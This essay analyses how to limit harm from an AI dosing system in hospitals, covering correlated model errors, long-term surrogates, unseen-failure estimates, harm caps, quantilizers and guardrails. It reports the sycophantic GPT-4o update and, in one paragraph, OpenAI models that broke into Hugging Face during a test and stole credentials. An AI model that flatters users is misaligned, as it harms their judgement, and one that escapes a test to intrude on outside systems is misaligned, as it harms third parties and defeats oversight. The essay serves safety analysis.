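Buying systems from several companies protects against shared flaws only if the systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

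Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. This comparison exaggerates the harm, since some of the applicants who got no interview were probably unsuited to the job and any good model would have rejected them.

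Taking a vote among models also helps less when they agree on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a wrong one.

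*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same correction to convert the overlap into a number of independent votes. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the errors of nine models from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about language.

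For the hospital group, the overlap matters most if one model checks another's doses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the dosing system is wrong in 10% of cases and the checker in 5%, independent errors would coincide in 0.5% of cases. With a correlation of 0.25, they coincide in 2.1%, about four times as often.

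Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false statement, using 15 models whose internal activity they could read. By one method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. By another method, it was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A hospital choosing a checker should therefore usually care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

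Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a serious objection to measurements of this kind in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two unrelated models will often agree simply because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When they adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement among language models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so, as they acknowledge, a question on which all models share a misconception looks like a hard question. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models seemed correlated only when the analysis also included models from other companies.

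Kohli's study avoids this circularity because it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about each question. In each of the three sets of questions, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. This suggests much of the overlap is real, though some questions may be hard for language models and easy for people. Either way, if a case is hard for every model, the patient gets a wrong dose and the check fails to catch it.

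Overlap can remain harmless for a long time under ordinary conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI coding assistants appear to be standardising how programmers write code, but that programmers still solve problems in diverse ways. If the common way of writing code has a security hole, many programs will have it. The group can limit how many patients depend on one system, but an ordinary year's results will probably not show how much this protects them.

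### Harm that appears after the trial

If kidney failure takes three years to develop, a three-month trial cannot directly show it, and about three million patients could receive the system's doses before the first cases appear. But waiting three years before expanding its use would delay a system that may prevent harm.

The patients randomly selected to go without the advice, who would help with monitoring, can also serve as a *long-term comparison group*. A group of 1% of patients, or 10,000 a year, would reveal slow changes in common outcomes but would be much less useful for rare ones. At the baseline rate of serious harm, 1 in 10,000, the group would have about 5 cases in five years. If the new system had doubled the rate, the same number of patients on it would have about 10. But if the rate had doubled for everyone for reasons unrelated to the system, the comparison group would still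 have 5 cases or fewer about 7% of the time. Five years of data would therefore provide only moderate evidence that the system was to blame.

The comparison group may also stop being a fair one. Doctors who learn from the system may apply what they have learned to patients treated without it, as the clinicians in Nairobi may have done. A harder problem arises if the system recommends stronger antibiotics, which may cure more patients this year but encourage resistant bacteria that spread to patients in both groups. Because both groups would get worse, comparing them would reveal little of the harm. To measure it, the hospital group would have to compare whole hospitals or regions over several years, which would give less precise results than comparing individual patients.

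Another approach is to use a *surrogate index*, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measurements. The hospital group would use old records to learn how a blood test after three months relates to kidney failure after five years. It would then run a three-month trial, predict each patient's risk from the blood test and compare the average risks with and without the system.

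In the old records, perhaps 11% of patients with a poor blood test later suffered kidney failure, compared with 1% of the others. If 6% of patients have a poor test under the new system and 4% under the baseline, the predicted rates of kidney failure are 1.6% and 1.4%. The new system would then have 2,000 more cases per million patients, and the group would know this almost five years early.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such a prediction:

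1. Nothing other than the treatment makes the two groups in the trial differ systematically, which randomisation ensures.
2. Once the short-term measurements and the patients' initial condition are known, the treatment provides no further information about the long-term outcome.
3. The relation between the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome is the same in the old records as in the trial.

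The second assumption is the hardest to defend for a new system. If its doses damage the kidneys in a way that the blood test doesn't detect for the first year, the index will miss the damage. The index can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases use of a service in the short term but causes more people to leave in the long term. In old records, frequent users may stay longer because they like the service, so pushing people to use it more won't necessarily make them stay.

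Surrogates have worked well in some commercial settings. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a case in which, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target directly by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice, so it mattered how the early measurements were combined. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) concludes from 200 tests at Netflix that the benefit of running more, shorter tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

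In medicine, another problem is that treatment often continues after the trial. Slightly high doses may cause no damage that a blood test can detect after three months, but destroy the kidneys after five years. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) extrapolates beyond the length of the trial, which requires further assumptions about how the effects build up. The hospital group can check such a forecast only by following some patients for the full five years, and by then engineers will probably have replaced the system several times.

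## Harms that nobody listed

The hospital group can follow patients for five years to look for kidney failure because somebody listed it as a possible harm. If a harm is missing from the list, a trial can look good on every measure while its participants suffer that harm. This is roughly what happened when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested model updates at the time. Staff ran each update on test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. They also ran safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. Experienced testers talked to the model to judge how it felt to use. A small number of users then received the update in an A/B test, a type of randomised trial. OpenAI compared the versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences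 between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

The results from the test questions and the A/B test looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

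OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model too eager to please. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so this weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test also judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so it was a poor way to detect that the training had gone wrong.

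Flattery was only partly an unforeseen harm. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery. But the company had no measurement of it that could stop a release, so the effect was much the same as if nobody had thought of it.

### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, one candidate version stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Suppose 52% of users truly prefer this flattering version in side-by-side comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55%, so the preference could be due to chance. With a million, it runs from 51.9% to 52.1%. The larger test would have made OpenAI nearly certain that users liked the new version, and so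 more confident about releasing it.

A small test can be enough to find an unlisted harm if it measures the right thing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so the measures that companies usually track in A/B tests improved while users' judgement got worse. Participants stated their intentions after only one conversation and may have acted differently later.

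Running more such tests could even add to the problem. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the practice to training. If a company keeps only the changes that make users come back, it is in effect optimising the model for retention, even if nobody intends that.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It is hard to judge how much weight the testers' unease deserves, because OpenAI did not report how often they had felt the same about harmless updates. But delaying an update for a week usually does little harm, so even a fairly unreliable warning can be worth acting on. OpenAI will still face pressure from users who prefer a more flattering model. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o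 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some of the remaining users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Flattery was common, but OpenAI missed it because no test checked for it. Other harms go unlisted because they are rare. Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear, without knowing what they are, by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once.

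Suppose the hospital group audits 100,000 decisions from shadow operation and sorts the failures by kind. Some kinds occur dozens of times, and 12 kinds occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case shows a new kind of failure is

kinds seen exactly once / number of cases = 12 / 100,000 = 0.012%

or about 1 in 8,300. Over a million decisions, the group should therefore expect about 120 failures of kinds that the audit never saw.

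This works because each of the 100,000 cases can be treated as the new one and compared with the other 99,999. Exactly 12 cases showed a kind of failure that none of the others did. A case picked at random therefore has a 12 in 100,000 chance of being one of these, and the next case should have about the same chance of showing a new kind of failure.

McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Operators chose three-letter sequences from a book, which they tended to open at the same pages. Turing wanted to know how likely they were to have used the current sequence before. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

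McAllester and Schapire added an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, whatever the true frequencies are:

upper bound = f₁ / n + (2√2 + √3) · √( ln(3/δ) / n )

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of cases. For the hospital group's audit, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.9%, some 240 times the estimate. A million decisions could then include up to about 29,000 failures of new kinds, instead of the estimated 120. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a later result that reduces the margin only to about 1.6 percentage points. The group would have to audit about 5.9 billion cases, or 5,900 years of decisions, to shrink McAllester and Schapire's margin to 0.012%.

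The bound is so loose because its margin depends only on the number of cases. The margin would be the same if 12,000 kinds had appeared once instead of 12. The group can get a much tighter bound by splitting its audit at random. It lists the kinds of failure in the first 50,000 cases, then counts how many of the other 50,000 show a failure not on the list. If there are 8, the arithmetic behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 14.4 / 50,000, or 0.029%. Adding the new kinds to the list can only lower the chance of another surprise, so this bound also holds for the list from the whole audit.

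The estimate can be badly off in relative terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can be accurate in relative terms for every possible set of frequencies, even with unlimited data. In the extreme case where no kind occurs exactly once in an audit, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which nobody should believe, while the split audit would still give an upper bound of at least 3 / 50,000.

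### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have a similar problem. In *fuzzing*, a tool feeds a program millions of automatically generated inputs and checks whether it crashes. If it never does, the tester still wants to know the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input will reveal an error. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, estimates this risk with the statistics ecologists use to estimate how many insect species they have yet to find in a rainforest. Böhme's "species" are the paths that inputs take through a program's code.

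In one test of libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images, the tool generated 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without a crash. Of the paths those inputs took through the program, 447 were taken exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447 / 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. A first crash would count as a new path, so the residual risk could not be higher than that. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen below 1 in a million.

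For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a much smaller upper bound after 12 hours, about 1 in 21 million, if the tool keeps generating inputs the same way. Böhme's figure is higher because it also counts new behaviour that is harmless. Counting all new behaviour helps testers find unlisted harms, because they can notice it without knowing what a failure looks like. The hospital group could similarly count new combinations of drug, dose and diagnosis, and have a pharmacist review each one.

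Later work found errors in both directions. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that the estimate can be far too high when one input reveals many linked things at once. In their example, the hundredth run of a program enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Their method instead counts the runs that contain anything seen just once. Only 3 of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's.

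The estimate can also be far too low, which is more dangerous. Many fuzzing tools choose new inputs based on what they have already found, so they become more likely to hit a particular error as the test goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators then substantially understate the risk, and that a tester may have to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reduce it to the intended level. People who test chatbots by adapting each request to the last answer probably face the same bias.

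### What the estimate depends on

The estimate depends heavily on how auditors decide whether two failures are of the same kind. If they count all wrong doses as one kind, perhaps no kind will occur exactly once, but if they separate wrong doses by drug and cause, 200 kinds might, and the estimate would be 0.2%. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such statistics for fuzzing partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw.

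Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply the idea to the situations a system meets rather than to its failures. They sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis and estimated that about 95% of patients have a diagnosis with fewer than five examples in the data. Such a high figure is almost inevitable when a few hundred patients are spread over so many diagnostic codes. Broader categories would lower it, but they can hide the unusual patient for whom the system fails.

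Good–Turing estimation also measures the frequency of failures, not their severity. The 120 new failures in a million decisions might all be misspelt drug names, or 12 of them might be fatal. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by how much harm it could cause. That works for situations that have occurred once or twice, but people can't weight a failure they haven't imagined.

An estimate of unseen harms also depends on future use resembling the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, tested a model twice through the same programming interface, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. After a change like that, an estimate based on the earlier test is of little use.

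Auditors can count only the failures they recognise, and OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same limit. The flattering answers must have appeared many times in the A/B test of April 2025, but an auditor who didn't regard flattery as a failure would have recorded none of them, so the Good–Turing estimate would have stayed the same.

### When the risk analysis is wrong

The hospital group can also try to rule out a harm by reasoning from how the system works. Suppose an engineer studies the software that sends doses to the pharmacy and calculates that a thousandfold overdose will get through once in a billion decisions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of harm only if the analysis is sound. The full probability is

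P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

where X means that the harm occurs and A means that the analysis is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineer overlooked something important, and that the overdose rate would then be 1 in 1,000. The second term is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The first term is so small that it hardly matters, so the total is 10,000 times the engineer's figure.

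Over a million decisions a year, this comes to 10 overdoses on average, but the group has a 99% chance of practically none and a 1% chance of about 1,000.

Serious mistakes in careful work are common enough to make a figure like 1% plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. In 1954, American physicists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

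Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. An analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance of destroying the Earth through one exotic process at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been there to observe it. In this case the flaw was harmless, and the corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion.

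### Are the extra numbers only guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows the chance of a flaw or the risk if there is one. Ord and colleagues largely accept this, especially for the risk given a flaw, and present their own figures as illustrations. But using the engineer's figure unchanged also requires a guess. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the overdose rate given a flaw would have to be well below 1 in 10 million for the total to stay near 1 in a billion. That guess is very optimistic, and few people who quote such figures defend it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough expert judgements are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

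The conclusion holds even if the guesses are far off. If the second term is a hundred times too high, the corrected total is still 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the engineer's figure. The correction matters most when the stated risk is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster involving black holes. The true risk may be that low, but no human argument is reliable enough to establish it.

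Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows how it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for a dosing system, because everyone can see how a dosing mistake would harm patients.

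The group could test for the 1% chance that the engineer is wrong by running the dosing system and a copy of the ordering software on 10,000 cases in shadow operation. If the true overdose rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no overdose is only about 1 in 22,000, so a clean result would practically rule out that rate. But if the overlooked flaw causes an overdose in 1 in 100,000 cases, the test has about a 90% chance of coming out clean. In that case, the total risk after a clean test would still be about 1 in 11 million, roughly 90 times the engineer's figure.

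A second analysis helps if it uses different reasoning. If two analyses each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. But if two engineers rely on the same wrong table of maximum doses, they have in effect produced one analysis.

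### Losses with no typical size

Even a group that has already seen many incidents may not know how bad the next one will be. Losses are *heavy-tailed* if large ones become rarer so slowly that a single loss can outweigh all the others together. Suppose that incidents with a dosing system follow this pattern:

| Patients harmed in one incident | Share of incidents | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
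| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.009% | 0.9 |

Incidents ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each incident size contributes equally to the average harm. In a typical run of 100 incidents, about 90 harm one patient, 9 harm ten and one harms a hundred, for an average of 2.8 patients per incident. If the next incident harms 10,000 patients, the average jumps to about 102. CrowdStrike's four successful updates were even less useful for predicting the one that failed.

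If the pattern continued to incidents of any size, the true average would be infinite, and the average of past incidents would never settle, however many there were. If incidents ten times as large are instead a hundredth as common, the average is only about 1.1, and past records are a fairly good guide. A group with 100 incidents can easily tell which of these patterns its small incidents follow, but not whether that pattern continues to sizes that have never occurred.

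The economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited knowledge can by itself create heavy tails. Suppose a yearly measurement follows a bell curve. If the curve is known exactly, the chance of a result six standard deviations above the average is about 1 in a billion. If its centre and width have to be estimated from ten years of data, a standard calculation that allows for errors in those estimates raises the chance to about 1 in 7,000. With a hundred years of data, it is still roughly 1 in 50 million.

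Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, combined such tails with losses that have no known upper limit. If losses grow fast enough as outcomes become more extreme, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis becomes much less useful in such cases. Data can lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes but never reduce it to zero, so the result depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about disasters that nobody has seen.

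William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about uncertainty and how people value extreme losses. Robert Pindyck noted that the infinite result disappears once the analyst puts any limit on the loss. A critique from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, adds that Weitzman assumed governments would do nothing to control emissions. Weitzman (2011) later said he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem's particular form.

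The critics are right that the infinite expected loss comes from the assumptions, and it cannot apply to a hospital group with a million patients. But a limit on the loss does not make the past average reliable. If harms follow the table's pattern, the true average is about 6.3 patients per incident when one incident can harm up to a million people, and 3.6 when it can harm at most 1,000. The record of 100 incidents, which averages 2.8, fits both equally well.

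## Limiting harm without predicting it

The hospital group can limit the size of an incident even if it cannot tell from its records how large one could become. If the dosing system is used for 100 patients a day and staff would stop any serious fault within ten days, such a fault can affect at most 1,000 patients, whether it is a confusion of units, a corrupted file or something nobody has thought of.

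The general form of this limit is

harm before a stop ≤ cases per day × worst harm per case × days to detect and reverse

In full use, the system would treat about 2,740 patients a day, so a fault that lasted ten days could harm up to 27,400 patients. If only 1% of patients were on the system, the same fault could harm at most 274. This bound is crude, because most faults would harm far fewer patients than they reach, but it doesn't require anyone to list the possible faults or estimate how likely they are.

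### What each factor requires

The group's daily cap on cases has to work even when the AI system fails, so it belongs in the pharmacy's ordering software. The software could accept 100 orders a day from the AI system's account and send all other patients to a doctor. A per-minute limit would also catch a fault that repeats the same order hundreds of times.

A strict cap makes learning about rare harms very slow. Suppose the group wants to ensure that no fault harms more than 20 patients, and needs five days to notice one. It can then give the system's doses to only 4 patients a day. After a year, 1,460 patients have had those doses, and even if none came to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is still about 1 in 490.

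The worst harm per case depends on what the system can do. The ordering software can reject any dose above a fixed maximum, and the group can start with drugs whose overdoses doctors know how to treat.

The number of days should include the time it takes to undo the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but restoring almost all the affected computers took ten days. Staff also need a *fallback*, another way of doing the work that they can switch to at once. For the hospital group, the fallback is doctors who still choose doses themselves. The group can help them keep up that skill by hiding the system's advice for a small random share of patients. Without a fallback, people may be unable to switch a system off even when they want to, as Wong and colleagues found with Epic's sepsis alerts.

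The group can also run separate versions in separate hospitals. If half the hospitals use one system and half use another, a flaw in one reaches at most half the patients. Provided the two systems don't share an underlying model or a table of maximum doses, this reduces the size of the largest incident, though not the average harm.

### Where the limit fails

The formula assumes that harm stays within the cases where it began. Suppose the system's choice of antibiotics produces a resistant infection in 10 patients, and the number of infected people doubles every week. After ten weeks, 10,240 people are infected, most of whom the system never treated.

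AI agents with network access can also cause harm far outside the cases that a cap counts. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, the intruder stole credentials and moved through the company's internal systems for most of four days. OpenAI did not acknowledge that the intruder was one of its own models until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A cap on the number of test runs would have done little to limit the harm, because a single run can do a great deal of damage. Cutting the internet connection would have been much more useful.

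A daily cap on patients limits harm less when the harm is slow to appear, because more people are treated before anyone detects it. If kidney damage takes three years to show, a system capped at 100 patients a day can treat about 110,000 people in that time. For slow harms, the group therefore needs a limit on the total number of patients, which it raises only after following the first patients long enough for such harm to show.

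Stopping the system also doesn't help patients who have already died. When the worst harm is death, the formula gives a number of deaths, and the group has to decide whether it could accept that many.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

The group can also limit how far the system departs from what doctors already do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a way to do this in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. Such an agent might cause a market crash because its goal doesn't penalize causing one.

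Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*, which does not look for the best possible action. For a dosing decision, it works as follows:

1. Start from the baseline policy, which gives each possible dose a probability, namely how often doctors would choose it for such a patient.
2. Rank the doses by a score, such as the predicted benefit.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the doctors' choices. With q = 0.1, these are the highest-scoring doses that together account for 10% of what doctors would do.
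4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how often doctors choose it.

The proof that this limits harm is short. Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline policy chooses action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops most actions and divides the probability of the others by q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. (If an action falls on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

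Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The left side is the expected cost under the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost under the baseline. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. The proof works for every cost, including the cost of harms that nobody listed.

A simple approximation is to draw ten doses from the baseline policy and give the one with the best score. Any particular dose is then at most ten times as likely as under the baseline policy, because it has only ten chances of being drawn.

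Doctors' doses seriously harm 1 patient in 10,000, so with q = 0.1 the harm rate can be at most 1 in 1,000. This is a poor guarantee, because it allows serious harm to 1,000 patients a year across the whole group, instead of 100. But the rate gets that high only if every harmful dose is among the best-scoring tenth. If the score is unrelated to harm, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

The guarantee is much more useful for mistakes that doctors almost never make. If they give a thousandfold overdose once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100 million, however high the overdose scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked it.

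*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted baseline would come from. The hospital group can use its doctors as the baseline, but engineers would have to train a model to imitate them, and that model may misjudge how likely rare actions are. If it assigns the thousandfold overdose a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a billion, the quantilizer could give that overdose to one patient in 10,000.

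### When harm depends on many decisions together

The limit of 1/q applies to one decision. If a harm requires a particular combination of k decisions, and the quantilizer makes each of them separately, the probability of that combination can rise by 1/q every time. The overall factor is

(1/q)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and six decisions, this is a million, so a combination that doctors would produce once in a trillion times could occur once in a million times.

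In the road example, suppose that 3% of the city's 10,000 drivers would take the side road on their own, and that a navigation app applies a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to each driver's route. The side road is faster for these 300 drivers, so it ranks first, and its probability rises from 3% to 30%, which is exactly the tenfold limit. But about 3,000 drivers now take the side road every day, and each loses 20 minutes compared with the main road. Under the baseline, that many drivers would almost never have chosen it on the same day.

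The group could avoid this by applying the quantilizer to whole plans. It would treat the doses of 100 patients as one plan and pick from the best tenth of plans, so any harm from the combination would become at most ten times as likely. However, this gives up most of the benefit. If the scores of single doses follow a bell curve, the best tenth are on average about 1.75 standard deviations better than doctors' usual choices. In a plan for 100 patients, good and bad choices largely cancel out, so the best tenth of plans are only about 0.18 standard deviations better per patient.

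Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a similar reason, which is that restricting everything an agent does would probably reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. The paper also describes a narrower method, in which engineers train an agent only on short-term outcomes and an overseer's approval. The agent then has no incentive to prepare an elaborate scheme whose benefits come many steps later. This could help with harm that one agent builds up over time, but it wouldn't prevent the traffic jam, where no driver's route involves a scheme.

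### Assuming the worst plausible theory

A quantilizer relies on a trusted policy. Another approach is to use a set of theories about how the world works to choose actions that would turn out acceptably even if one of the worse theories were true.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that gives each theory of the world a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. Before each action, it selects the most probable theories until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then prefers the plan with the best worst-case result across these theories.

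Such an agent would avoid anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a *mentor*, a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the action when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious plan, or when every plan could turn out to be worthless. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and defers to it less and less often.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as every hospital in the group giving thousandfold overdoses on the same morning. The agent has a certain chance of never being the first to cause a given event:

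chance ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true theory, and c is the initial probability of a twin theory divided by w. The twin makes the same predictions as the true theory until the event happens, but predicts that the agent never receives any reward after that. If the twin starts out a thousandth as probable as the true theory, c is 1 in 1,000.

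The proof relies on the twin. Until the event happens, the two theories fit the data equally well, so experience can't rule the twin out. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the twin into account. An action that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, because its theories already include a twin for every event up to some level of complexity.

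The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, it needs a β of 99.99995% to have a 95% chance of never causing the event. Cohen and Hutter point out that having the mentor choose every action for a long period before the agent takes over can raise w.

The result also holds only if the true theory is among those the agent considers and the mentor does not cause the catastrophe either. The guarantee ends once an event has happened for the first time, so it does not protect against harm that already occurs under current practice. There is no known limit on how long the agent takes to become as good as the mentor. A computer could run the agent only with a very simple set of theories.

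*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) examines how often an agent needs help from a mentor to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. It points out that most learning algorithms essentially try everything and see what works. It proves that, in general, an agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking the mentor in a fixed share of cases. That share can shrink towards zero if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is also safe in similar ones. The second condition is doubtful in a hospital, because two patients with nearly identical charts can differ in something that nobody wrote down.

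### A safety check for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same caution to single actions. It proposes a *guardrail*, a separate program that estimates the risk of each action and blocks those above a limit. The paper compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee always follows its most pessimistic member, it will never underestimate the risk, but a member with a very implausible theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are plausible given the data.

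Suppose three theories predict how a certain dose will affect a certain patient:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the dose causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 10 |

The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 1 in 900. Most of it comes from theory C.

The guardrail checks the theories in order, starting with the most probable. It treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α = 5%, it keeps A and B and drops C, so the highest risk under any remaining theory is 1 in 1,000. With α = 0.4%, it also keeps C, and this bound rises to 1 in 10.

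Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds for all actions, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. If that probability was 10% and the group wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.5%. The guardrail then has to use the bound of 1 in 10 and would probably block the dose, even though the risk is 1 in 100,000 under the most probable theory.

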